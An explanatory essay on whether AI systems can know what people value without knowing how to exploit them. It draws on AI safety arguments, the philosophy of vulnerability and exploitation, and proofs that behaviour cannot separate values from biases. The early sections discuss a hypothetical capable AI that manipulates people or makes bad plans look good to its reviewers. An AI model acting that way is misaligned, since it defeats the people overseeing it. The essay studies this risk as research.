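# Where to draw the line between value-relevant and exploitation-relevant knowledge about people

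## The proposal to limit an AI's knowledge of people

An AI system that deals with people usually contains some *human model*, meaning whatever inside the system lets it represent or predict what people want, think or do. A film recommender has a crude one, an estimate of which titles a viewer will pick. A chatbot that answers a worried message gently has a richer one. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have argued that very capable systems should have poor human models or none at all. Their main worry is manipulation: influence that works by steering a person other than through their own assessment of reasons. (Philosophers dispute the exact definition.)

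Most people also want AI systems to do what people want, which requires some knowledge of people. One compromise is to give a system *value-relevant knowledge*, which helps it work out what a person wants or what is good for them, but not *exploitation-relevant knowledge*, which helps it influence a person against their wishes or interests. The line between the two is hard to draw because the same fact about a person can serve both purposes.

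### The manipulation argument

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case for caution at length. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They wrote about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work. They used "human model" broadly, to include imitations of human thinking and anything a system learns from people's stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval.

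They distinguish what people want, upon reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan that looks good after a quick read. They hold that human models capture these procedures. Their example is a system that predicts very accurately whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a system has learned when people say yes, including when they say it by mistake.

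The argument from there to manipulation has roughly these premises:

1. The first very capable system may differ from the one its builders intended, because of ordinary bugs or because the builders misunderstood their own design.
2. What a system does depends on what it knows, and a bug changes that dependence in ways nobody planned.
3. A good psychological model of people makes it much easier to manipulate them, or to hide things from them, since it predicts their mistakes, their oversights and their reactions.
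4. A system with an accurate human model is therefore only a small deviation away from one that manipulates people. In the post's words, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."
5. People will struggle to catch the deviation, because they check the system with the same judgement that the system has modelled.

A transit system illustrates the last premise. Engineers ask an AI to design one for a new city, but first they test the AI on made-up cities and review its plans. If the AI has no human model, the fact that a plan looks good is decent evidence that it is good. If the AI has one, the plan may look good because it suits the reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 candidate plans are good, and that reviewers pass 18 of those and 8 of the 80 bad ones. The probability that a passing plan is good is then 18/26, or about 69%. If the AI makes the bad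 plans look better, so that 48 of them pass, the probability drops to 18/66, or about 27%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one thing from another. A human model raises the mutual information between the AI's outputs and the reviewers' judgement, so the review is a less independent audit. They grant that the problem remains without the model, because engineers who keep debugging an AI until its plans look right are also selecting, though more weakly, for plans that fool them.

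The argument includes no experiments. Premise 3 is easy to believe, but premise 4 relies on a spatial metaphor, and nobody has measured the distance it refers to. Premise 3 also treats a good psychological model as a single unit, which matters for the compromise. If a system could know what people want without knowing how they go wrong, premise 3 would be much weaker.

Other dangers in the post would remain, though. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a system that has learned human values and, through a bug, pursues them with the sign reversed. They also imagine outsiders who threaten the things people value in order to extort concessions from a system that cares about those things. Value-relevant knowledge is enough for both. A perfect line between the two kinds of knowledge would therefore answer the worry about manipulation and leave these others where they were. (The post adds two more speculative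 concerns: that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that modelling people might produce unplanned agents inside the system.)

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. Even if it can prove theorems or manufacture things atom by atom, somebody still has to turn those abilities into a future that people would want. Explicit instructions tend to leave out things people care about, and to fill those gaps a machine has to work out what people would have meant. Even tasks that look independent of people reveal something about them, since a transit system is built for passengers and a puzzle contains information about whoever set it. Human models may also improve performance on many tasks.

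They advise modelling people very well to the extent that it is a good idea, and not at all to the extent that it is a bad one. They ask for more research on systems without human models, but do not regard their arguments as decisive.

### The behaviorist genie

*Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, presents the idea of a partial human model. Arbital is an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A "genie", in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vocabulary, is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie understands material objects and technology extremely well but is allowed to model minds only with an approved class of models. The name refers to behaviorist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing what goes on inside the head.

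Arbital sketches two ways to build an AI with limited knowledge of people. In the first, the AI notices whenever a problem is about to become a problem about minds and sends it to the approved models. In the second, engineers use known algorithms that do not improve themselves, and human monitors approve each new subject before the AI may model it. The monitors would never approve the subject of manipulating programmers. They would need to be very vigilant, especially if the AI opened a new subject every second.

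The first design also needs an alarm that reliably detects every attempt to model a human or anything humans have partly affected. This requirement is demanding because such things include prices, roads, software and nearly every sentence ever written.

The article then allows an exception for the programmers. The AI might have a more sophisticated model of some of their intentions, "but still not one good enough to psychologically manipulate the programmers". This would let the AI understand what they mean without knowing enough to manipulate them. The article gives no test for when a model of intentions becomes good enough for manipulation. It also concedes that the overall restriction is "very severe" and would block obvious ways of finding out what people value.

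### Two objections

The comment appended to the article is by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback. He could imagine the concept becoming relevant one day but thought it too improbable to spend time on while more urgent problems remained. He would be shocked if people gave up so much effectiveness for safety. He thought they would do so only if they were extraordinarily well coordinated and every other reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed.

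His other reason is about safety. He found it hard to picture engineers more or less controlling an AI until it starts thinking about people. If control breaks down at that point, he argued, something is deeply wrong with the design, and the fault will probably do damage in another way. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes to keep an AI ignorant of people instead of controlling it. It has less force against someone who wants that ignorance as a second safeguard in case the controls have an unnoticed flaw, and premise 1 of the manipulation argument is about flaws of that kind.

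Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected more directly to the compromise in a written reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. An AI system could do a very large number of things, and each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities, so twenty bits pick out one behaviour from about a million. A general rule such as "other things equal, have little impact" supplies only a few bits. The most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. But Shah argues that a system with a good idea of what people want already understands them very well, so it can model them, with all the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. Avoiding those dangers requires giving the system fewer bits, which limits how useful it can be.

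He agreed that few researchers were working on systems without human models. He thought the work would matter only in unusual futures, such as one where a single developer gets far enough ahead to do without the most useful systems. Otherwise competitors would build those systems.

Shah's premise about usefulness seems right, but the step from knowing what people want to understanding them in the way manipulation requires is doubtful. The information that reveals a person's goals may be largely different from the information that reveals how to defeat them. If so, his objection fails, but if the two are mostly the same, the compromise won't work, even with better engineering.

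### Human models in present systems

Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI to develop human models far more readily if it learned from human text and video than if it learned in a computer-generated virtual world. Developers of language models chose human text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains that a system that must predict text does better with some grasp of emotion, because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one.

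Anthropic asked its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about 171 emotions and recorded the internal activity that went with each. These patterns also became active on other documents that expressed the same emotion. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol and asks for advice. When the researchers raised the dose towards a lethal one and changed nothing else, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger, so it was responding to more than emotional words. Anthropic thinks the model probably represents many other psychological states for the same reason.

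Researchers also build human models on purpose. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. It is meant to predict what people will do in any experiment described in words.

Evidence that a chatbot forms a model of the particular person it is talking to is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that simple classifiers could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal activity with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that classifiers given only the wording of the conversation, without using a language model, scored 0.92 to 0.98. The chatbot may still have a model of its user, but the published accuracies do not establish that it does.

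The closest existing practice to removing such knowledge from a model, or keeping it from forming, is to filter the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering kept a model of 6.9 billion parameters from acquiring selected harmful knowledge, and that the model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it that knowledge. *DETER* (2026) used smaller models, with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and actively suppressed the learning of medicine during the initial training. This made the knowledge substantially harder to restore than filtering alone did.

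Knowledge of people is harder to filter out than medical knowledge because it is spread across novels, complaints, love letters and product reviews, rather than concentrated in textbooks and journals. It may also be hard to separate from other abilities inside a model. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) located small sets of parameters that affect theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel, and found that the same parameters affect the model's understanding of language. Separation may still be possible, but crude removal would probably damage much more than the ability to manipulate.

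Theory of mind is also useful on both sides of the proposed line. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes it as helpful for understanding and satisfying human goals, and as necessary for manipulation and deception. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) warns that a system with an inaccurate picture of its users may pursue the wrong goal or misread what someone tells it.

### Ana, Ben and Carla

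Three invented people illustrate the difficulty, and three terms help to describe them. A person has a *preference* when they want one thing more than another. A *bias* is a systematic departure of a person's choices from what would serve their own goals. *Influence* is any effect that someone's words, offers or arrangement of the options has on what a person thinks or does. Most influence is harmless, including good advice.

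Ana has asked her AI assistant to help her save money. The assistant has learned that she bets online when she is lonely at night. It can use that knowledge to suggest that she block the betting site after ten or ring her sister, but a betting company could use it to send her a free bet at half past eleven.

The assistant learned this about Ana by watching her, and could not have learned it from general research on gambling. Vuorinen, Savolainen and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of stress and loneliness on gambling and gaming problems*, surveyed 1,530 Finns at six-month intervals, up to six times. Among the 753 who answered every time, people under more stress had more gambling problems, and the same person had more problems at times of greater stress. Loneliness had no significant effect in either comparison, though a second analysis that did not separate the two found a link. *The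 Role of Social Deficits in the Link Between Social Gambling Motives* also cites earlier work in which loneliness is a robust predictor of problem gambling. Even so, surveys six months apart would be unlikely to detect what happens on one bad night.

Shah's objection has some bite here. An assistant that did not know about the loneliness might count the bets as evidence that Ana likes betting, and conclude that she wants to save less than she said. It needs the fact about her weak hours in order to get her preference right. (The problem has an exact form, in which a planner, the process that turns a person's values into behaviour, can trade off against a reward function, a numerical stand-in for the values themselves.)

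Ben is a student who wants frank comments on a draft but gives up if the first sentence is critical. His reaction is not unusual. *Unpacking the Impact of Writing Feedback Perception on Self-Regulated Writing Ability* reviews research in which learners who took feedback badly had less confidence and wrote worse, although this association doesn't show which came first. An assistant that knows how Ben reacts can open with something the draft does well and then tell him that the argument fails on page two. It could also use that knowledge to keep him happy and coming back, without ever mentioning the problem. A rival who knew the same fact could get Ben to abandon the draft by opening with harsh criticism.

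**Carla** is choosing a funeral for someone she loved, and grief makes her spend more. An assistant that knows this can compare prices for her and suggest that she decide tomorrow, but a funeral seller can use the same knowledge to show her the most expensive coffin while she is crying. Her case is the least clear because the extra spending may not be a bias. Even on reflection, she may want to spend more on the funeral than on anything else that year. An assistant that treated her grief only as a source of error could talk her out of a funeral she would have been glad she paid for.

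## What a psychological vulnerability is

Ana's lonely nights, Ben's reaction to criticism and Carla's grief all give other people a way to influence them. Anyone who wants to build an AI that does not know how to exploit people has to say which of these facts are weaknesses, and why. For this proposal, a *vulnerability* is a disposition that someone can use to influence a person against their own values or interests. A disposition is a tendency that appears under particular conditions, as a glass's fragility shows when someone drops it. Philosophers who work on vulnerability in medicine, welfare policy and consumer law disagree about several parts of this definition.

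### Vulnerable to whom, and to what

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin treated vulnerability as a relation, in which a person is vulnerable to particular agents with respect to particular threats to their interests. On this view, Ana is vulnerable to an online bookmaker with respect to her savings. Her sister may know just as much about her evenings, but Ana isn't vulnerable to her in the same way because her sister doesn't sell bets. In a passage that the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes, Goodin adds that there must be an agent who can choose whether to cause or avert the harm. He allows this agent to be metaphorical, so a recommendation system could presumably qualify whether or not it really makes choices.

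Goodin argued that the more one party can affect another's interests, the greater that party's duty to protect them, however the situation arose. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, object that it matters how someone became vulnerable, so a bookmaker who drew Ana in with free bets would owe her something that a passer-by would not. They also think that a bare duty to protect people invites paternalism. An assistant that took over Ana's bank account would protect her savings but do nothing for her ability to run her own life.

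In *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics*, the philosopher Paul Formosa describes vulnerability as a relation in which *x* is susceptible to *y*, inflicted by *z*. He finds Goodin's version too narrow because it ties vulnerability to dependence, where people are harmed by not getting what they rely on someone else for. People are also vulnerable to strangers who attack them. This matters for manipulation because the victim of a scam usually never depended on the scammer for anything. Formosa adds that *y* has to be bad for *x*, so nobody is vulnerable to a pay rise unless it is actually harmful to them.

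### Where vulnerabilities come from

Rogers and colleagues distinguish three overlapping kinds of vulnerability by their source. *Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a body, feelings and needs, and from depending on other people. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances. A flood leaves an insured family in a rich country vulnerable for a few weeks, but it may permanently ruin a family in a poor country. *Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from abusive relationships, unjust institutions, or attempts to help that backfire. Rogers and colleagues give the example of people with cognitive disabilities, who need care and whose carers sometimes abuse them.

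They also distinguish dispositional from occurrent vulnerability. Roughly, the first is about what could happen to someone, and the second is about what is happening now. Everyone could suffer from hunger, but most people in rich countries are not in danger of starving today.

Carla's case contains at least two of these kinds. Her capacity for grief is inherent, and her Friday deadline for the funeral is situational. If the funeral director comforted her and then used her trust to sell her a better coffin, that would add a pathogenic vulnerability. The taxonomy sorts vulnerabilities by origin, not by how someone would use them, so an AI designer can't use it to decide what a system may know. It does show that much of Carla's vulnerability lies outside her mind, since a seller who knew nothing about her psychology could still take advantage of the deadline.

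Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) apply this taxonomy to online commerce in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*. European consumer law assumes an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant, with exceptions for certain vulnerable groups. Helberger and colleagues argue that vulnerability has become the norm online. The operator of an app can record what each user does, show different versions of a page to different users, keep the version that brings in more money, and repeat the process. Over time the operator can also build a *persuasion profile*, an estimate of which kinds of appeal work best on a particular person.

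An operator who works this way doesn't need to understand why one version works better than the others. Exploitation-relevant knowledge can therefore be a table of test results with no obvious psychology in it. A designer who searched an AI for beliefs about loneliness or grief would miss this kind of knowledge.

One of their examples is Pokémon Go, a free phone game in which players walk around to find and hatch virtual creatures. Players can pay small sums for "incubators" that hatch eggs. The game's developer, Niantic, can change which creatures hatch, see how incubator sales respond, and then announce a limited event with popular creatures and a bulk discount. Another is health apps, whose makers ask for a user's trust and data in order to help, and thereby learn how to sell to that user. These cases make it plausible that companies look for whatever gets people to pay. They are weaker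 evidence that companies get people to act against their own values, since many players presumably like the incubators they buy.

The claim that systems *create* vulnerability can mean that they trigger a disposition people already have or that they produce a new one. A limited-time offer does the first when it triggers a player's tendency to hurry, and a health app does the second when it builds up a user's trust over a year. Helberger and colleagues go further and argue that a company makes its customers dispositionally vulnerable by holding persuasion profiles of them, even if it never uses the profiles. This follows from the relational view. If a bookmaker buys Ana's betting history while she is asleep, she wakes up more vulnerable to that bookmaker, although nothing about her has changed.

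The OECD's *Consumer vulnerability in the digital age* (2023) likewise concludes that most, if not all, consumers may now experience vulnerability. Formosa discusses an old objection that if the word applies to everyone, it no longer distinguishes the people who need protection. He answers that vulnerability comes in degrees, so everyone can be somewhat vulnerable while a few people are much more so. Helberger and colleagues also accept that it comes in degrees, since two people may share a susceptibility to manipulation and run very different risks.

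### What exploitation adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. Unfairness matters in this definition because people can use a weakness for gain without anyone objecting, as when a chess player attacks a hole in an opponent's defence.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that some exploitation benefits both sides. Someone who charges a lost hiker $1,000 for a bottle of water in the desert leaves her better off than if they had never met, because she would otherwise die. She can still complain that she did worse than she would have in a fair deal. An unequal split of the gains does not explain what is wrong, because if she values her life at a million dollars, she receives 99.9% of the total gain.

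Wertheimer proposes that a fair price is the one that would emerge in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special unfair advantage of the other's decision-making capacity or of special vulnerabilities in the other's situation. The hiker's capacity to decide is unimpaired and her trouble lies entirely in her situation, whereas Ana's trouble at half past eleven lies at least partly in how she decides. Strictly, only Ana's vulnerability is psychological, though a system that knew enough could exploit both.

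The proposal to limit an AI's knowledge can drop two conditions from the encyclopedia's definition of exploitation, so knowledge can be exploitation-relevant even if the exploiter gains nothing and the transaction isn't unfair. Philosophers usually require that the exploiter benefit, which distinguishes exploitation from plain abuse. But an AI that talked Ben out of finishing his essay would harm him just as much if nobody benefited. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a transaction unfair, and a designer cannot wait for them to settle it.

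### Bias, emotion, need and ignorance

A bias becomes a vulnerability only when someone can use it against the person who has it. People tend to do what they believe most others do, which is often a sensible shortcut and sometimes a mistake. *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a chapter of Deceptive Design by the interface designer Harry Brignull, describes an experiment with the British tax authority in which 100,000 taxpayers received reminder letters with one of five messages. The most effective message said that nine out of ten people in the UK pay on time and that the recipient was in the very small minority who had not yet paid. Brignull sees nothing exploitative in this, because the information was true. It also matters that the taxpayers owed the money, because true information can also be used to exploit people. A bookmaker could truthfully tell Ana that thousands of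 people are betting right now.

Emotion is often a sign of what a person values. In *Care and vulnerability*, May (2024) describes caring about something as finding it important and feeling a loss, such as grief or anger, if it is threatened. He also asks whether someone could care without the sense of loss. On this account, Carla's grief is part of having loved someone, so an assistant that knows about it knows something about her values. Her vulnerability is narrower, perhaps that when she is upset she agrees to the first coffin she sees to end the conversation.

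A need puts pressure on a person even when their thinking is sound. Someone who has forgotten their lunch will pay more for a sandwich than they would have that morning, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shop does nothing unfair by selling them one. Their hunger gives no shop owner much power if there are ten sandwich shops on the street, but it becomes a serious vulnerability when one seller controls the only food within reach.

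Ignorance usually ends when someone supplies the missing fact, but a disposition tends to persist after the person is told about it, which gives a rough test for telling them apart. A man about to buy a used car with a failing gearbox will change his mind as soon as the seller tells him about it. Telling Ana that she bets when she is lonely may change nothing. A seller can exploit ignorance too, but the remedy is to inform the buyer, and an AI can do that only if it knows what people don't know.

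### The comparison with software

Writers on online persuasion often compare people to computers. Deceptive Design quotes Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, who describes psychological warfare as a kind of hacking in which the weak points are flaws in how people think. The comparison has some merit, because a hacker and a manipulator both study how a system responds to inputs, find an input that produces an unusual response, and use it to get a result the owner would not want.

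In software, "flaw" has a fairly clear meaning. Suppose a mail server's specification, the document that describes what the program should do, requires a correct password before anyone can read a mailbox. A tester discovers that typing a user name of 5,000 characters opens every mailbox on the server. She can show that this is a flaw by comparing the program's behaviour with the specification. Real specifications have gaps, and programmers do argue about whether something is a bug, but the program still has an owner who can say what it is for.

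There is no specification for how Ben should behave. If he wants to become a good writer, giving up after a critical first sentence is a serious weakness. If he writes only because he enjoys it, stopping when it becomes unpleasant may be the right choice. His behavior is the same in both cases, so calling it a weakness assumes something about what he values.

Formosa makes the related point that a rock that breaks in half has merely changed, but if the rock is an ancient artefact, it is damaged. The break is the same, but it counts as damage because there is a standard for what makes the artefact's condition better or worse. Unlike artefacts, people have their own views about the standard.

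Consistency might serve as a specification for people. An observer would not need to know what anyone values, only that the same person should not choose differently for no good reason. Some known effects fail this test. In one study that Deceptive Design describes, Dan Ariely showed two versions of a subscription page for *The Economist* to 100 students each. One version offered web access for $59 or print and web together for $125, and 32 students chose the combined subscription. The other version added print alone, also for $125. Nobody chose print alone, but adding it raised the number who chose the combined subscription to 84, even though an option nobody wants is a poor reason to spend another $66.

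Consistency is a useful test, but it only suggests that the page influenced the students' choices. It doesn't show which version brought them closer to what they wanted. The decoy may have pushed them into buying a magazine they would never read, or helped them notice a bargain. The test also misses Ben, because he consistently gives up. Comparing people with the average person is no better, because most people may share a weakness, and someone unusual may just want unusual things.

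This means engineers implementing the proposal can't compile a list of human weaknesses, delete it from a system and leave the question of values for later. If they list "spends more while grieving" as a weakness, they have already taken a position on what Carla should want for the funeral.

### Exploitation that needs no weakness

Some ways of moving people against their interests work even on someone with no biases. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasts brute force, which has to overcome an opponent's strength, with coercion, which exploits the opponent's wants and fears. To coerce someone, one has to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him". The victim has to understand what will bring on the harm and believe that complying will avert it. Complying also has to be less bad for the victim than the harm, or they have no reason to give in.

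In one of Schelling's examples, taken from a historian, Genghis Khan forced captives, including children, aged fathers and favourite sons, to march in front of his army so that they would die first if the defenders resisted. The tactic worked because the defenders loved their sons, and they were not mistaken to love them.

A smaller case has the same structure. A man has stolen the letters Carla received from the person who died, and he threatens to burn them unless she pays him $500. The letters are worth $2,000 to her. She pays, because that leaves her $1,500 better off than refusing would. But she is $500 worse off than if he had returned the letters without a demand. Her reasoning is sound, so measuring only how well she chose among her options would reveal nothing wrong. The man needed to know nothing about her except that she treasures the letters.

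A briber can also use knowledge of what a person cares about. An official who wants to pay for his mother's operation may take money to approve an unsafe building. His wish to help his mother makes the offer tempting, but it is not a defect. Whether the bribe moves him against his own values depends on how much he cares about doing his job honestly. The people who move into the building are at risk either way, and no definition centred on the influenced person will capture that harm.

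Appeals to generosity are harder to judge because most of them are harmless. The British government tested eight versions of a web page on more than a million people who had just renewed their vehicle tax. Of those who saw a plain request to join the organ donor register, 2.3% joined. The most successful version first asked whether they would have a transplant if they needed one, and 3.2% joined. Deceptive Design reports that the government's behavioural team attributed the higher rate to a "reciprocity" bias. The question could just as naturally be called an appeal to fairness, a value most of the new donors would probably stand by. But a fake charity could use the same sense of fairness to empty their bank accounts, and a hospital can get unpaid overtime from nurses who will not leave their patients without care.

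Close relationships provide this kind of leverage too. The forum post *If all trade is voluntary, then what is "exploitation?"* describes a hypothetical man who would find it much harder than his girlfriend to find a new partner. She uses this to extract one concession after another, and he accepts each because he does not want to lose her. The post defines exploitation as casually using the power to inflict severe losses, so that one person gains a dollar by making the other lose ten.

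These cases are a serious problem for the proposed line, since the value-relevant knowledge is itself the leverage. But systems that know a person's values are not all equally dangerous, because extortion also requires the power to carry out a threat, or at least to make one believable. An assistant that can only talk to Carla cannot burn the letters. An extortionist also benefits from knowing how a person responds to threats, because threatening someone who never gives in achieves little. Limits on what a system can do may therefore protect people from extortion more than limits on what it knows about their values.

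Carla's love for the dead person counts as a vulnerability under the definition, because someone can use it to get her to act against her interests. That doesn't mean she would be better off without it. Formosa observes that a person can avoid all risk of disloyal friends by having no friends, but that this is not worth doing.

### What a usable definition must specify

A designer who wants to keep some knowledge out of a system cannot work with the instruction "do not learn people's vulnerabilities". A usable description has to name the disposition, the party that could use it, the influence that would trigger it, and the standard by which the result counts as harm. For the three cases it might look like this:

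| Person | Disposition | Influencer | Influence | Standard of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bets when she is lonely at night | A betting company | A free bet at half past eleven | Her wish to save money |
| Ben | Gives up if the first sentence is critical | A rival | Harsh criticism at the start | His wish to improve the draft |
| Carla | Spends more while grieving | A funeral seller | The most expensive coffin, shown while she is crying | What she would endorse on reflection |

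The description of Ana has to include who is influencing her and how. Otherwise it would cover her sister's phone call as well as the bookmaker's free bet, since both respond to her loneliness. It also needs a standard of harm, because without one there would be no reason to object to the free bet.

The standard is the hardest part to specify. Philosophers offer at least two. Goodin uses a person's interests. Helberger and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joel Anderson's definition, on which people are vulnerable to the extent that they cannot prevent things that would undermine what they themselves take to be important. The two standards differ when someone sincerely wants what is bad for them. If Ana decided, calm and sober, that she would rather gamble than save, the free bet might still harm her interests, but it would no longer undermine what she takes to be important.

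A standard also needs a baseline, because the hiker is better off than if she had met nobody but worse off than if she had met a fair seller. In Carla's case, a system would also have to infer what she would endorse on reflection, and its most plentiful evidence is what she does.

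## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from weaknesses

An assistant that watches Ana for a year will know very well when she saves and when she bets, but even a long record of her behaviour can't by itself show which of the two she really wants. Computer scientists infer goals from behaviour using *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program observes someone's choices and works backwards to the goals that would explain them, much as economists do with consumers. It can work well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%.

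Such a program needs an assumption about how people's goals lead to their choices, usually that people choose what is best for them apart from random slips. This is reasonable for drivers on familiar roads, but Ana bets when she is lonely, so her bets are not random. The program will infer that she likes betting on lonely nights if it treats the bets as good choices, or that she wants to save if it treats them as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour alone can show which inference is correct.

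### Policies, planners and reward functions

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe a person using three mathematical objects. A *policy*, π, is what the person would do in each situation, including situations that never come up. A *reward function*, *R*, represents what the person values by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner*, *p*, is the process, including its biases, that turns the person's reward function into their policy.

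A planner takes any reward function and returns a policy. Ana's planner determines what she does given her actual values, and also what she would do if she cared only about gardening. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are *compatible* with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

The AI's task is to find the right pair of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming the AI knows the person's policy π perfectly, so it can already predict everything the person will do. Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π.

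Nobody believes that Ana has a planner like that, but more plausible planners cause the same trouble. Suppose that each evening she is either calm or lonely, and either saves or bets. Her policy is to save when calm and bet when lonely. *Regret* is how much worse a person does, by their own reward function, than they could have done. For a single evening, it is the value of the best action minus the value of the action she takes. At least four sets of values fit:

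| Reading | Save / bet when calm | Save / bet when lonely | Regret when calm | Regret when lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mood | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gambler | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the saver reading, Ana always does better by saving, but loneliness makes her bet. Loneliness is then a vulnerability, because a bookmaker who reaches her on a lonely night finds her acting against her own values. If she is lonely on six nights a month, she loses 6. On the mood reading, betting is worth more to her when she is lonely, so she chooses well every night and has no vulnerability. On the gambler reading, her mistake is saving on calm evenings, as if she were too timid to do what she enjoys. On the reversed reading, she chooses the worse action every night.

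All four readings fit her behaviour exactly, and all four give the same forecast for next Tuesday. Ana did ask her assistant to help her save, which seems to favour the saver reading. But a policy includes what a person says, so her request is one more action that each reading can accommodate. (On the mood reading, she simply makes such requests when she is calm.)

Counting the planners that fit each reward function doesn't help either. If every action is worth either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible reward functions, and Ana has four possible policies. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the 16 reward functions, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, planners. For every reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners return Ana's actual policy. Someone who started by treating all planners as equally likely would therefore learn nothing about her values from watching her.

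### More data and its limits

Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine a reward function. Doubling every number in Ana's reward function doesn't change what she does, but this ambiguity is harmless because her preferences stay the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer watches a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between values and biases can remain even with more observation, because the AI in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting already knows what Ana would do in every environment.

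*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof of a limit on an observer's accuracy. Suppose two worlds produce the same record of Ana, but the assistant should block the betting site in one and leave it alone in the other. Because the assistant sees the same record, it blocks the site with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Another ten years of the same kind of record would not change this bound.

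Armstrong and Mindermann take a similar bound from earlier work. Whatever an AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. In Ana's case, an assistant that blocks the site on a lonely night has a regret of 1 if the mood reading is right, and one that leaves the site alone has a regret of 1 if the saver reading is right. If the assistant tosses a coin, its expected regret is 0.5 under either reading, and no other rule has a lower worst-case expected regret.

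### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule that philosophers call Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then construct three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy and which almost nobody would accept as an account of a person:

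- The indifferent pair combines a planner that always returns π with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. Ana wants nothing, and everything she does is habit.
- The greedy pair combines a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to anything else. Ana wants to do exactly what she does.
- The anti-greedy pair reverses both parts of the greedy pair. Ana hates everything she does and does it for that reason.

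Regret is 0 in every situation under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and 1 in every situation under the anti-greedy pair. (The paper prints the last figure as −1, but its definition gives +1.) An AI would conclude that Ana has no vulnerabilities if it settled on either of the first two pairs, and that every choice she makes is a mistake if it settled on the third.

In Ana's small example, the greedy pair is the mood reading. That reading is plausible, since a person may well want to bet when lonely and save otherwise. It becomes absurd when extended to her whole life, because she would also have to want every typing error she makes and every train she misses.

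Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy. This takes very little code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few lines of code also turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing the signs of a sensible planner and a sensible reward function also takes only a little code, so an accurate account of Ana's values and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

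Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the account people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and sometimes change within one person, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour despite a very long search.

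They call this last part a conjecture, and it is the weakest step. A complicated account can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. If Ana's brain contains something like values and a separate process that acts on them, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain both, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. How much this helps depends on how much longer they are. A standard way to apply Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. A ten-bit gap would make the right account about a thousand times as likely as a given rival, but a one-bit gap would make it only twice as likely. Nobody knows how large the gap is, or whether there is one, and it depends partly on the programming language. The proofs establish that simplicity does not guarantee the right account, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests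 but still a serious problem for anyone who planned to rely on simplicity.

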